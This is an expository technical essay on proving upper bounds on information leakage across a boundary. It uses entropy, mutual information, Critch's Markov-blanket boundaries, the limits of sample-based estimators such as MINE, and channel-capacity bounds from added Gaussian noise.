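# Certifying Small Information Flow: Upper Bounds from Channel Capacity, Noise and Differential Privacy

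## What does it mean to certify that little information crosses a boundary?

An upper bound on information flow is a proved limit on how much someone on one side of a boundary can learn about the other side. Designers of secure hardware want such limits for the keys inside their chips, and statistical offices want them for the personal records behind their published tables. Some researchers who study agents and living systems use the idea more abstractly, defining the edge of a system by how little information crosses it except by the proper routes. The tools for proving these limits come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948.

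The running example is a sealed module that holds a secret S of 256 binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the rest. Once an hour the module issues a report Y. Its owner wants to claim that "no more than U bits get out." A bit of information is different from a binary digit, and "get out" is vague until the owner specifies the route, the time period, and what the reader already knows.

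### Measuring what a report gives away

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone looks at it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

and the unit is the bit. The module's secret has 2²⁵⁶ equally likely values, so H(S) = 256 bits, the most that 256 binary digits can have. Digits and bits part company once the odds are uneven: a digit that comes up 1 only a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, worth about 1.44 bits, and the secret comes to about 177 nats. For readers who want the full theory, Polyanskiy and Wu (2025), in *Information theory*, go from Shannon's classical results to modern uses in statistical learning.

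Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty when a second variable comes into view. Write H(S|Y) for the entropy of the secret that remains, on average, after someone has read the report. Then

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y).

If the report copies the first eight digits of the secret, 248 bits of uncertainty remain and I(S;Y) = 8 bits. Suppose instead that the report contains only the first digit, and a random fault flips it one time in ten. A reader who sees a 1 can then be 90% sure that the secret's first digit is 1. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that digit, so the report carries 0.531 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the secret and the report are independent.

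There is an equivalent definition through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is zero only if P and Q agree, and it is not an ordinary distance because swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The mutual information is the average, over all secrets s, of the divergence of the distribution of reports under s from the overall distribution of reports. In the faulty one-digit case, a secret that starts with 1 produces the report 1 with probability 0.9, while over all secrets the report is 1 half the time. The divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.531 bits, the same number as before. Proofs tend to use this second form because it describes how differently the module behaves under different secrets, which its designer controls, rather than what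 the reader knows.

But readers usually have some prior knowledge. Conditional mutual information, I(S;Y|K), measures how much someone who already knows K learns about the secret S from the report Y. It can be smaller than I(S;Y). For example, a reader who already has the first eight digits of the secret learns nothing from a report that copies them. It can also be larger, which is the dangerous case. Suppose K is a key of 256 random binary digits, and the report is the secret with a digit flipped wherever the key has a 1. Without the key, the report is pure noise, so I(S;Y) = 0. A reader with the key can undo the flips and recover the whole secret, so I(S;Y|K) = 256 bits.

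The chain rule adds up the flow over successive reports:

I(S;Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁).

If the first report gives digits 1 to 8 and the second gives digits 5 to 12, each carries eight bits alone, but the second adds only four to the first, for a total of 12. Two reports can also carry more together than the sum of what they carry alone. If the module sends the key in the first hour and the flipped secret in the second, each report alone carries nothing about the secret, but the pair carries all of it. So limiting each report separately does not limit the total over a day. The owner needs a limit on what a reader who has all the earlier reports learns from each new one. Those limits can be added up, so 0.01 bits an hour comes to 0.24 bits a day and about 88 bits a year.

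What makes such limits worth proving is the data-processing inequality. Suppose that some result Z depends on the secret only by way of the report, so that the three form a chain S → Y → Z. Then

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y).

The proof uses the chain rule, by which I(S;Y,Z) equals both I(S;Y) + I(S;Z|Y) and I(S;Z) + I(S;Y|Z). The term I(S;Z|Y) is zero because Z adds no information about S once Y is known. The term I(S;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y). For example, if the faulty digit passes through a second line that also flips one digit in ten, the final digit is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.320 bits, down from 0.531.

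Anything a reader does with the report counts as processing, including methods that nobody has invented yet, so a bound on I(S;Y) still holds when computers get faster. The inequality also applies to steps before the report. If the module first computes an internal value T from the secret, and the report depends on the secret only through T, then the chain S → T → Y → Z gives I(S;Z) ≤ I(T;Y), and it is enough to bound the link from T to Y. These bounds hold only if the chain describes every route to the secret. A reader with a second route, such as an antenna beside the module, does not get Z from Y alone, and the inequality no longer applies to what that reader can learn.

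### Inside, outside and the boundary between them

Unlike the module, many systems have no obvious casing. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) proposed a definition of a boundary meant to cover everything from a cell membrane to a national border. He hopes it will clarify problems including AI containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through restricted outputs.

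Critch starts from the complete state of the world at each time step and assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. He then splits the state into four parts:

- the viscera V, which is the interior. In the module this is the secret and the working memory.
- the active boundary A, the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls. Here it is the line that carries the report.
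- the passive boundary P, the features that the outside mainly controls. Here it is the socket where requests arrive.
- the environment E: the room, the reader and the rest of the world.

Everything belongs to exactly one of the four parts. The parts need not be separate regions of space, and critics doubt that real boundaries split cleanly into A and P.

With a perfect boundary, the outside would influence the inside only through P, and the inside would influence the outside only through A. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's post, uses a person as an example. Light reaches the eyes, which signal the brain, and other people learn what someone thinks from words and actions, not by reading the mind directly. It also notes that some leakage always remains, such as viruses getting in and brain waves radiating out.

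Critch puts a number on the leakage in each direction. Infiltration, the inward leak, is

Infil = Agg over t of I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P),

where primes mark the next time step and Agg is some rule for combining the steps, such as an average, a discounted average or a maximum. Imagine an observer who knows the module's whole present state, inside and boundary. The formula gives how much better that observer could predict the module's next interior state and next output by also knowing the environment. Requests through the socket do not count, because the observer already sees P. An attacker who aims a laser at the chip and sets a memory cell according to a coin toss does count, for one bit in that step.

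Exfiltration is the mirror image:

Exfil = Agg over t of I((P′,E′); V | A,P,E).

Critch calls the boundary "a perfect information boundary" when both quantities are zero and an "approximate directed Markov blanket" when they are small. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and outside independent once their values are known. "Directed" refers to the separate outward and inward channels, A and P.

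He also interprets infiltration as the error of the best rule for predicting the system's next interior state and action from V, A and P alone. When error is measured by KL divergence, that rule's average error at any time step equals the infiltration in that step, so no such rule can be exactly right unless infiltration is zero. When infiltration is small, an observer can describe the system well as making its own decisions from its own state and perceptions.

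### Around the boundary and through it

Exfiltration in Critch's sense leaves out an obvious leak. If the module prints its entire secret in the hourly report, A contains the secret. Critch's formula is conditional on A, and looking inside the module doesn't help an observer who already knows A predict the room's next state. Exfiltration is therefore 0 bits, even though the module has revealed all 256 bits of the secret.

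Critch intends this. He wants to find the boundary of a system that acts, and a report is an action, so information that leaves in a report has left through a legitimate channel. This would be a very bad definition of confidentiality, because a secret disclosed in a report would not count as a leak.

Security writers use "exfiltration" more broadly. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, adopts the definition used by NIST, the US standards institute, which is "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Under this definition, an unauthorized transfer counts whatever route it takes. NIST's guidance on prevention, which myctrl.tools reproduces, therefore covers managed interfaces as well as the outer edge of a system. It recommends checking the volume and type of traffic and watching for steganography, the hiding of a message inside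 an innocent-looking one. A companion control, in myctrl.tools' *Analyze Traffic And Covert Exfiltration*, also lists steganography among the covert means. A report whose spelling mistakes encode the secret passes through the permitted output, but a security officer would still call it exfiltration.

The chain rule connects the two usages. Let L stand for everything that reaches the outside other than the report, such as heat or stray radio emission. For a reader who already knows K,

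I(S;Y,L|K) = I(S;Y|K) + I(S;L|Y,K).

On the left is the total outflow. The term I(S;Y|K) is the flow through the boundary, by way of the permitted output. The term I(S;L|Y,K) is the flow around it, and like Critch's formula it is conditional on the output. From here on, "exfiltration" and "infiltration" keep Critch's narrow meaning of flow around the boundary, and "total outflow" means the sum. Four cases, for a reader with no prior knowledge, show how the terms behave:

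| What the module does in one hour | Flow through (bits) | Flow around (bits) | Total outflow (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole secret | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| Prints a blank report and radiates one secret digit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints one secret digit and radiates the same digit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin, flips one secret digit if it lands heads, prints the result and radiates the toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |

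When the radio signal repeats the report, the flow around the boundary is zero even though the module has a working radio leak. If the owner later silenced the report, the digit would still leave by radio. In the coin-toss case, neither the report nor the radio signal alone reveals anything about the digit, but a reader with both can recover it, so testing each route separately would miss the leak.

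Critch's quantity differs from the owner's in two further respects. First, it covers everything in V, whereas the owner cares only about S. For example, a radio signal that reveals the state of the module's clock counts as exfiltration but harms nobody. This difference does not invalidate proofs, because S is part of V and so, by the data-processing inequality, any upper bound on what leaks about V is also an upper bound on what leaks about S.

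The choice of Agg matters because the maximum and the average can both be small even when the whole secret leaks. Suppose the module radiates one new digit an hour until all 256 are out, which takes eleven days. The maximum over time steps is 1 bit. The average over a year is 0.03 bits an hour, and it approaches zero over longer periods. The owner of a secret therefore needs the sum, though an average suits someone who asks whether a cell or an animal maintains its boundary.

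### What a certificate contains

A certificate consists of a number U, a proof that the flow is at most U, and a list of the assumptions the proof depends on. For the module whose one-digit report passes through a fault that flips it one time in ten, U is the fault's channel capacity, 0.532 bits per report (rounded up, because rounding down would make the bound false). The proof is that channel capacity is the largest mutual information the fault allows for any input, so the bound holds however the module chooses the digit.

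The 0.532-bit limit on the flow through the report depends on two assumptions. The flips must be random, at the stated rate, and independent of the secret, of one another and of anything the reader knows. The report must also contain only the single digit, so the module must not encode further digits in the minute at which it reports. For U to cover the total outflow, nothing may leave by any other route. If something does, 0.532 bits still limits the flow through the report, but the owner has no limit on the total.

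The certificate U = 256 holds for every module, with no assumption about its workings, because nothing can carry more information about S than S contains. This certificate is useless, but any certificate with a smaller U must rest on assumptions about the module, and it is only as good as the owner's grounds for believing them.

An estimate of I(S;Y) is weaker than a certified upper bound because it may be above or below the true value. An analyst computes it by loading the module with many known secrets and recording the reports. A lower bound is proved, but it only guarantees that at least a certain amount of information crosses the boundary, so it can't certify that the flow is small. For example, a tester who can always recover eight of the secret's 256 bits from one report has proved a flow of at least eight bits, but hasn't shown whether the report also reveals anything about the other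 248.

Work on Markov blankets gives a recent example of both. The Gray–Scott model simulates two chemicals that react and diffuse, forming spots that then divide. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) takes the net flow of the two chemicals across a spot's edge as the candidate blanket and estimates, in nats, the conditional mutual information between inside and outside given that flow. The estimator degrades sharply as the number of variables grows and could not run on the full chemical fields, so the analysis uses a reduced description. By the data-processing inequality, reducing the description of inside and outside cannot raise the true value. The paper therefore treats a positive result as a lower bound on what a richer description would give.

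A lower bound suits the paper's question, since any truly positive value is enough to refute perfect screening. The module's owner needs an upper bound, which the inequality doesn't provide. Suppose an analyst summarises the reports, estimates the flow at 0.01 bits, and has enough data to trust the figure. The true flow from the full reports could be 0.01, 8 or 256 bits.

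## Why can samples not prove that the flow is small?

A better estimator or more reports would not necessarily settle which of these figures is right. Several popular estimators train a program, called a critic, to tell real pairs of secret and report from shuffled ones. The real pairs come from test runs with known secrets, and the analyst makes the shuffled ones by matching each secret with a report from another run. If the reports carry no information about the secrets, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and no critic can separate them. But the owner cannot conclude from a critic's failure that the reports carry no information.

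### A critic's score is a lower bound

These estimators rest on an inequality that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published in 1983. Let the critic be any bounded function T that assigns a number to a pair. Then, in nats,

I(S;Y) ≥ E_real[T(S,Y)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(S,Y)],

where the first average runs over real pairs and the second over shuffled ones. The right-hand side is the critic's score, and it is high when T gives large values to real pairs and small values to shuffled ones.

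To see why the score can't exceed the mutual information, let P be the distribution of real pairs and Q the distribution of shuffled pairs, so that I(S;Y) = D(P‖Q). Multiply the probability of each shuffled pair by exp T and rescale so that the total is 1. This gives a new distribution Q_T, the critic's implied model of the real pairs, and a line of algebra shows that

score = D(P‖Q) − D(P‖Q_T).

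The score is lower than D(P‖Q) by D(P‖Q_T), which measures how badly the critic's model fits the real pairs. A divergence is never negative, so the score is at most D(P‖Q). The gap is zero only for the best critic, the logarithm of the ratio of P to Q.

For the faulty one-digit report, the best critic gives ln 1.8 to a pair in which secret and report match and ln 0.2 to a pair in which they differ. It scores 0.368 nats, which is the full 0.531 bits. A cruder critic that gives 1 to a match and 0 to a mismatch scores only 0.404 bits. An analyst who had only the second score could not tell that 0.127 bits were missing.

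Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE; Belghazi et al., 2018) trains a neural network as the critic to raise the score. A score near zero after training could mean that there is little information to find, or that this network, trained this way, did not find it. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) reports this problem in language models split between a user's device and a remote server. The model's internal activations pass between the two, and earlier evaluations had reported MINE scores near zero for activations that a defence was supposed to protect.

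Politis and Pappas give a counterexample that needs no neural network. Let the input be one of 256 equally likely symbols, and let the channel copy it to the output, so that all 8 bits leak. A critic that gives 0 to every input-output pair then scores 0 − ln 1 = 0. They point out that a second lower-bound estimator would not help, because two lower bounds still do not give an upper bound on the leak. They treat a near-zero score as a failure of one family of critics to detect anything. Related variational methods do give upper bounds, but they require the channel's probabilities, which can be available when the noise comes from a known source.

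### Large flows are also hard to prove

So far we have assumed exact averages. An analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of pairs, which makes a high score unreliable too. A rare pair with a large T can dominate the average of exp T over shuffled pairs. A kind of pair with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never appearing among N samples. A cautious analyst must allow for such a pair, and this alone keeps the guaranteed score at or below ln N.

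McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every other method has a similar limit. Suppose a method turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound is correct with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution. Statisticians call such a method distribution-free. Then, for any distribution at all and any N of at least 50, the method reports no more than

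2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. For a million samples the limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits. If the module printed its whole 256-bit secret, a distribution-free method would need about 3 × 10³⁷ samples before it could reliably report the full amount.

The proof builds a second distribution that has a small divergence but can produce the same samples. Suppose the analyst knows P completely, has N samples from Q, and wants a lower bound on D(P‖Q). Let Q′ be a mixture that follows Q with probability 1 − 1/N and P with probability 1/N. Since Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, none of N samples from Q′ comes from the P part, and the samples are then distributed exactly as if they came from Q. So if a method gives a false lower bound for Q′ with probability at most δ, it reports a bound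 above ln N for Q with probability at most 4δ, however large D(P‖Q) is.

For mutual information itself, McAllester and Stratos use a variation on this trick. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on entropy. They take a distribution with very many rare values, keep the kN² most likely ones, and replace the rest with kN² equally likely values. The new distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most 2 ln N + ln 2k. The change can be detected from the samples only if one of the rare values appears twice, which is unlikely for the same reason that two people in a small group rarely share a birthday. With k = 34, the constant ln 2k is 4.2, which is below the 5 in the theorem.

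The result contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper, which stated that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to an error in the theorem's proof, which applied a standard inequality for averages to T instead of exp T. The corrected sample size grows exponentially with the largest value T can take. The limit also matters outside the study of secrecy. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, trained networks to maximise such lower bounds on the mutual information between pairs of images and found that the networks captured only part of what the images had in common.

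This limit does not apply to the module's owner, who knows that the secrets are uniform. Suppose a fixed decoding program recovers the whole secret from the report in each of 1,000 trials. With 95% confidence, its error rate is then at most 0.3%. Fano's inequality, which uses the error rate to bound the remaining uncertainty about the secret, puts that uncertainty below one bit, so the report must carry at least 255 of the 256 bits. Knowing the secret's distribution therefore makes a large flow easy to prove if somebody has found the decoder, but it does not help comparably in proving that a flow is small.

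### A random table passes for noise

Two modules each print one byte, which has 256 possible values. The first ignores its secret and prints a fresh random byte, so its flow is zero. The second looks up its secret S in a table f, which lists a byte randomly chosen in advance for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets, and prints that byte as its report, Y = f(S). Since the secret determines the report, the flow equals the entropy of the report, which is 8 bits, less a negligible amount because the table is slightly uneven. Mutual information counts these 8 bits whether or not the analyst has seen the table, because the table is a fixed part of the channel and a reader may have a copy.

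An analyst collects N pairs from one of the two modules, each with a newly drawn secret. As long as all the secrets differ, every byte from the second module comes from a different entry in the table, and the maker chose those entries independently and at random. The pairs then have exactly the same distribution as pairs from the first module, so the analyst cannot tell which module produced them, whether with a statistic, a neural network or expert judgment.

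Suppose the analyst has a method that turns N pairs into an upper bound U, and that for every possible channel the bound is correct at least 99% of the time. It has to be correct for the second module whatever the table contains, so there it must report about 8 bits in at least 99% of cases. The first module produces the same data unless a secret repeats. For the first module, therefore,

P(U ≥ about 8 bits) ≥ 0.99 − P(some secret repeats).

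With a trillion pairs, the chance of a repeat is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴. An even chance of a single repeat takes about 4 × 10³⁸ pairs, which would take about 10²² years to collect at a billion pairs a second. The method will therefore almost always report 8 bits for a module that leaks nothing. The owner knew this limit before collecting any data, because a report with 256 possible values can carry at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

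An analyst who controls the module, however, can load the same secret twice instead of waiting for it to repeat. The second module would print the same byte both times, while the first would print a different one in 255 cases out of 256. For one-byte reports, enough repeated runs on enough randomly chosen secrets give a statistical upper bound. This bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the module behaves under test as it does in service, so it doesn't rest on samples alone.

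Even this analyst can miss the flow if the reports are longer. Suppose the module prints a 256-bit random number R, followed by its secret with a bit flipped wherever g(R) has a 1, where g is another fixed random table. Each run uses a new R, so the pattern of flips is new and unrelated to earlier ones. Until some R repeats, the reports look like independent random bits, even if the analyst has loaded the same secret a million times. Anyone with a copy of g can undo the flips and read all 256 bits of the secret.

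Encryption has the same effect with a short key instead of the table. If the module encrypts its secret with a secure cipher before printing it, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the reports from random digits, however many reports they collect. Politis and Pappas describe a weaker case, in which the activations were multiplied by a secret rotation matrix. A decoder on the network could then recover only 3.71% of tokens, but the server, which held the matrix, could restore everything.

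### With a continuous secret, more data never helps

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, give a version of the random-table argument that starts from estimators. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the output is one of K symbols. They divide the interval into M equal bins and use a table to assign each bin a symbol. Then they take any estimator that converges to the true value as data accumulate, and fix a sample size N large enough that the estimate is nearly zero when input and output are independent.

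Next they make M so large that two of the N inputs almost never fall into the same bin. Averaged over all possible tables, the data then look like independent pairs, so at least one table must make the estimator return nearly zero. But the input determines the symbol, and the true flow is close to log K, the most that K symbols can carry. A larger N would reveal the flow through this table, but the estimator would fail again on a table with enough additional bins.

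The argument about the two modules shows that an estimator that gives a value near zero on pure noise also gives a value near zero on some channel that leaks as much as possible. A method that never underestimates the leak must therefore return log K for pure noise, where K is the number of outputs. A continuous secret never takes exactly the same value twice, so this holds at every sample size, and log K is the only upper bound left.

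If the output is also continuous, even that bound no longer holds. Pichler and colleagues construct an output that is usually independent noise but, with a small probability ε, is a copy of the input with an error of at most e⁻ᵃ. The flow is at least aε nats. If ε is much smaller than 1/N, the N samples probably contain no copy, yet a large enough value of a can still make the flow arbitrarily high.

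Statisticians face the same obstacle when they predict yes-or-no outcomes and want an interval for the probability that Y = 1 at a given value of X. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that if X is continuous and the interval has to be valid for every distribution, it must also be valid for the outcome itself, which is always 0 or 1. Suppose Y is a fair coin toss whatever the value of X, so the correct answer is always 0.5. A 90% interval still has an average length of at least 0.9, however large the sample. This is because the data cannot exclude the possibility that some rule fixes every outcome in advance, in which case the probability is always 0 or 1.

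Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, analyse the cases between a continuous input and one with only a few possible values. If X has M equally likely values and the analyst has n samples, the interval can shrink only if n² is much larger than M, which is when repeated inputs become common. Its best possible length is then proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). The analyst doesn't need to have seen most of the values, because the inputs that repeat provide evidence about the rest. For the module, M is 2²⁵⁶, so n would have to be well above 3 × 10³⁸. Lee and Barber also show that the limit stays the same when the analyst knows the distribution of X exactly, so knowing that the secrets are uniform doesn't help the owner here.

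*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) shows the same difference between lower and upper bounds for the number of peaks in a distribution. With enough data, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, since another peak may be too slight for the sample to show. Donoho's procedure finds the smallest number of peaks among all the distributions compatible with the data. Looking for the largest number would give no useful answer, because some compatible distribution always has more peaks. The same limit applies to information flow, since there may be more dependence at a finer scale than the analyst has seen.

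### Flow around a boundary can be harder still

With ordinary mutual information, an analyst can at least prove that some flow exists. The permutation test compares the real pairing of secrets and reports with many random re-pairings, and signals a flow if the real one stands out. It controls the false-alarm rate for every distribution. It will miss some leaks, as any test must. *BET on Independence* (2016) shows that no test can be uniformly consistent against all forms of dependence.

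Critch's exfiltration and infiltration are conditional quantities, and conditional flow can be harder to detect than unconditional flow. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that the permutation test has no counterpart when the conditioning variable Z is continuous. If a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which they are, then it detects any actual dependence with a probability of at most 5%, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

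We can hide a copy of X in the distant decimal places of Z. Anyone who knows the new Z exactly then knows X, so X and Y are independent given Z. But this changes Z so little that the data are practically the same as before. A test that must not report dependence for the altered data therefore can't report it for the original data either.

The Gray–Scott study conditions on a continuous chemical flow, so even a positive estimate needs an assumption about the distribution before it counts as proof. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that if values of Z repeat, an analyst can shuffle the data within each group that shares a value and obtain a valid test with some power. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, lists the assumptions that researchers use when Z is continuous, including a known parametric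 model, a known distribution of X given Z, and a guarantee that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z.

### What a finite secret costs to test

Since a digital secret has a finite number of values, enough samples must eventually contain repeats. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, calculated how many samples are enough. The tester has to tell a channel with zero flow from one with a flow of at least ε, and has to be right at least two times in three. If there are d_S possible secrets and d_Y possible reports, with d_S at least as large as d_Y, the number of samples needed is

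N ≈ min{ d_S^(3/4) d_Y^(1/4) / ε , d_S^(2/3) d_Y^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) },

up to constants and logarithmic factors. No tester can do better than this by more than such factors.

For a threshold of 0.01, a report of 8 binary digits and a secret of 32, the first expression is smaller and gives about 7 billion samples, more than the 4.3 billion possible secrets. Collecting them at one report an hour would take over 750,000 years. For the module's secret of 256 binary digits, the second expression is smaller and gives about 7 × 10⁵⁴ samples.

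Both figures are far above the number of samples at which the first repeat is likely, about 77,000 for the 32-digit secret. A single repeat is weak evidence because two random bytes agree once in 256 times anyway, and a flow of 0.01 bits makes agreement only slightly more common. The tester therefore needs a great many repeats to notice the difference.

Using a different measure of dependence doesn't avoid this problem. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, had already solved the same testing problem for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their formula for the number of samples also contains the term d_S^(2/3) d_Y^(1/3)/ε^(4/3), which again comes to 7 × 10⁵⁴ for the 256-digit secret and a distance of 0.01.

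The number of samples needed rises further if the reader may already know something. For conditional mutual information, Seyfried and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples and conjecture that it is also necessary. With a 32-digit secret, an 8-digit report and a 32-digit key the reader already has, their formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ samples, about three million times as many as without the key.

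The test is also designed for a narrower question than the owner's. If the module passes, the owner gets a statistical upper bound, because a flow of 0.01 or more would probably have made it fail. But only a module with a flow of exactly zero is guaranteed a good chance of passing. If the true flow is 0.001, the tester may pass or fail the module, and Seyfried and colleagues count either result as correct. Real hardware usually leaks a little, so an owner could collect all 7 billion samples and still see an acceptable module fail. Their formula gives the number of samples needed to distinguish a flow of zero from a flow of at least ε, but not the number needed to distinguish a small flow from a large one.

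### The missing assumption has to come from the design

Smoothness makes an upper bound possible. Pichler and colleagues prove this for variables whose values lie in a known, bounded range and whose probability density has a slope of at most L, a known limit. They divide the range into cells, count the samples in each, and calculate the entropy from the counts. Because the slope is limited, the density can't vary much within a cell, which rules out fine-grained random tables. Mutual information is a combination of three such entropies, so in principle the method can bound it too. The samples must greatly outnumber the cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

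Nobody can check the value of L from the same data. A density that looks smooth at the scale of a million samples may be a random table at the scale of a trillion, and then the confidence statement is wrong with no sign of it in the data. Pichler and colleagues conclude that such assumptions can only come from what the researcher already knows about the system. Sometimes the designer can make the assumption true, for example by adding Gaussian noise of known strength to a signal. The slope of the resulting density then stays below a limit that depends only on the noise.

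## How does a known source of noise give an upper bound?

A designer who adds Gaussian noise of known strength also knows the channel p(y|x), the probability of each output y given the value x before noise is added. Knowing p(y|x) in advance lets the designer derive an upper bound without samples.

### Choosing a reference distribution

The divergence form of mutual information compares p(y|x) with the overall distribution of outputs, p(y). The module's owner usually doesn't know p(y), because it depends on how often the module sends each input. But the owner can put any fixed distribution r in its place. Split the ratio p(y|x)/p(y) into p(y|x)/r(y) times r(y)/p(y), and average the logarithms:

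I(X;Y) = E_x[D(p(y|x)‖r)] − D(p(y)‖r).

The last term is a divergence, so it can't be negative. Dropping it gives

I(X;Y) ≤ E_x[D(p(y|x)‖r)] ≤ max_x D(p(y|x)‖r).

Poole, Ozair and colleagues give this proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) and trace the first inequality to a 2003 paper by David Barber and Felix Agakov. Unlike the average in the middle, the maximum on the right doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so that bound holds whatever the module sends, even if someone has tampered with its software.

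Suppose the report is a single digit, and a circuit flips it with probability 0.4. Take a fair coin as the reference. If the module sends a 1, the output is 1 with probability 0.6, and the divergence from the fair coin is

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.0291 bits, rounded up.

A 0 gives the same figure by symmetry, so the circuit can carry at most 0.0291 bits, however the inputs are chosen. If the owner picks a worse reference, one that gives a 1 a probability of 0.7, the two divergences become 0.033 and 0.278 bits, and the bound is 0.278 bits. This bound is almost ten times as large but still valid, because a bad guess about r only makes the bound looser.

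### Channel capacity is the best such bound

The best reference gives the channel capacity C:

C = min_r max_x D(p(y|x)‖r).

Every r gives a limit that holds for all input distributions, so the capacity can't exceed any of those limits. To show that one of them equals the capacity C, take a channel with finitely many inputs, find the input distribution with the largest mutual information, and let r* be the distribution of outputs it produces. If the output distribution for some input x diverged from r* by more than C, the module could raise the mutual information by sending x slightly more often. But the mutual information is already at its maximum, so no input's output distribution diverges from r* by more than C.

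For the flipped digit, r* is the fair coin, and the capacity is 0.0291 bits. A module that sends a 1 nine times in ten leaks less, about 0.011 bits. The capacity also limits the leak to a reader who already knows something, such as a key K, as long as K is independent of the noise. K may change which inputs the reader expects, but the capacity is an upper bound for every input distribution.

A wrong belief about the noise is more serious than a poor reference, because it can make the bound false. If the circuit actually flips 39% of digits, the capacity is about 0.035 bits, a fifth more than the owner claimed. Near a flip rate of 50%, the capacity shrinks with the square of the distance from 50%, so the capacity at 45% is only about a quarter of the capacity at 40%.

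### A report with Gaussian noise

A useful report will usually contain more than one digit. Suppose it is a list of eight numbers, which we can treat as a point in eight dimensions. If the report's norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) is above 1, the module first clips the report by scaling it down to a norm of 1. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 2 to each number.

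For a clipped report m, the output is a Gaussian centred on m, with variance σ² = 4 in each of the d = 8 dimensions. As the reference, take a Gaussian centred on zero with a slightly larger variance, τ² = σ² + 1/d = 4.125. The divergence between the two, in nats, is

½ [ (dσ² + ‖m‖²)/τ² − d + d ln(τ²/σ²) ].

Since ‖m‖² is at most 1, the first fraction is at most (dσ² + 1)/(σ² + 1/d), which equals d and cancels against the −d. In bits, what remains is

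(d/2) log₂(1 + 1/(dσ²)) = 4 log₂(1 + 1/32) = 0.178 bits.

This is the exact capacity if the squared norm only has to be at most 1 on average, and Gaussian inputs achieve it. Gaussian inputs sometimes exceed any fixed limit, so clipping rules them out, and the clipped report's true capacity is a little lower.

Here the designer picks the noise and then works out the bound. PAC privacy instead finds the noise by simulation, and differential privacy scales it to the effect of a single record.

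### Why the clipping has to be enforced

The proof uses ‖m‖² ≤ 1 for every report. If the module could send reports of norm 1,000, the same formula with 1,000² in place of 1 would give a bound of almost 60 bits per report. A tester can't rule this out by looking at old reports, since the module might send a report that large only once in a billion. Every report therefore has to be clipped after the last computation that involves the secret and before the noise is added. Clipping after the noise doesn't work, because a report with an enormous norm would swamp the noise, and the clipped result would still show the report's direction almost exactly.

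Halder, Sadhukhan and Palit (2026), in *TADP-RME*, use the Gaussian bound for a method that adds noise to data records. Their formula contains the average squared norm:

I(X;Y) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + E‖X‖²/(dσ²)).

This version tolerates a few records with large norms, but it requires knowing the average squared norm. If one record in a million has a norm of 10,000, it raises that average by 100, and an owner who checked a few thousand records would probably miss it. Halder and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every record is first clipped, meaning projected onto a ball of fixed radius.

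In their experiments, the radius is 1, and one of the datasets is MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 at its strongest and 0.06 at its weakest. With these settings, the formula gives an upper bound of 6.9 bits per image under the strongest noise and 169 bits under the weakest. Identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, so even the 6.9-bit bound doesn't guarantee that the digit stays hidden. A simple classifier identified the digit correctly 27% of the time under the strongest noise and 90% under the weakest.

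A designer can sometimes do without clipping if the computation cannot spread its outputs far apart. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. If every input has a norm of at most 1, every output then lies within L of f(0), and a reference centred on f(0) gives

(d/2) log₂(1 + L²/(dσ²)).

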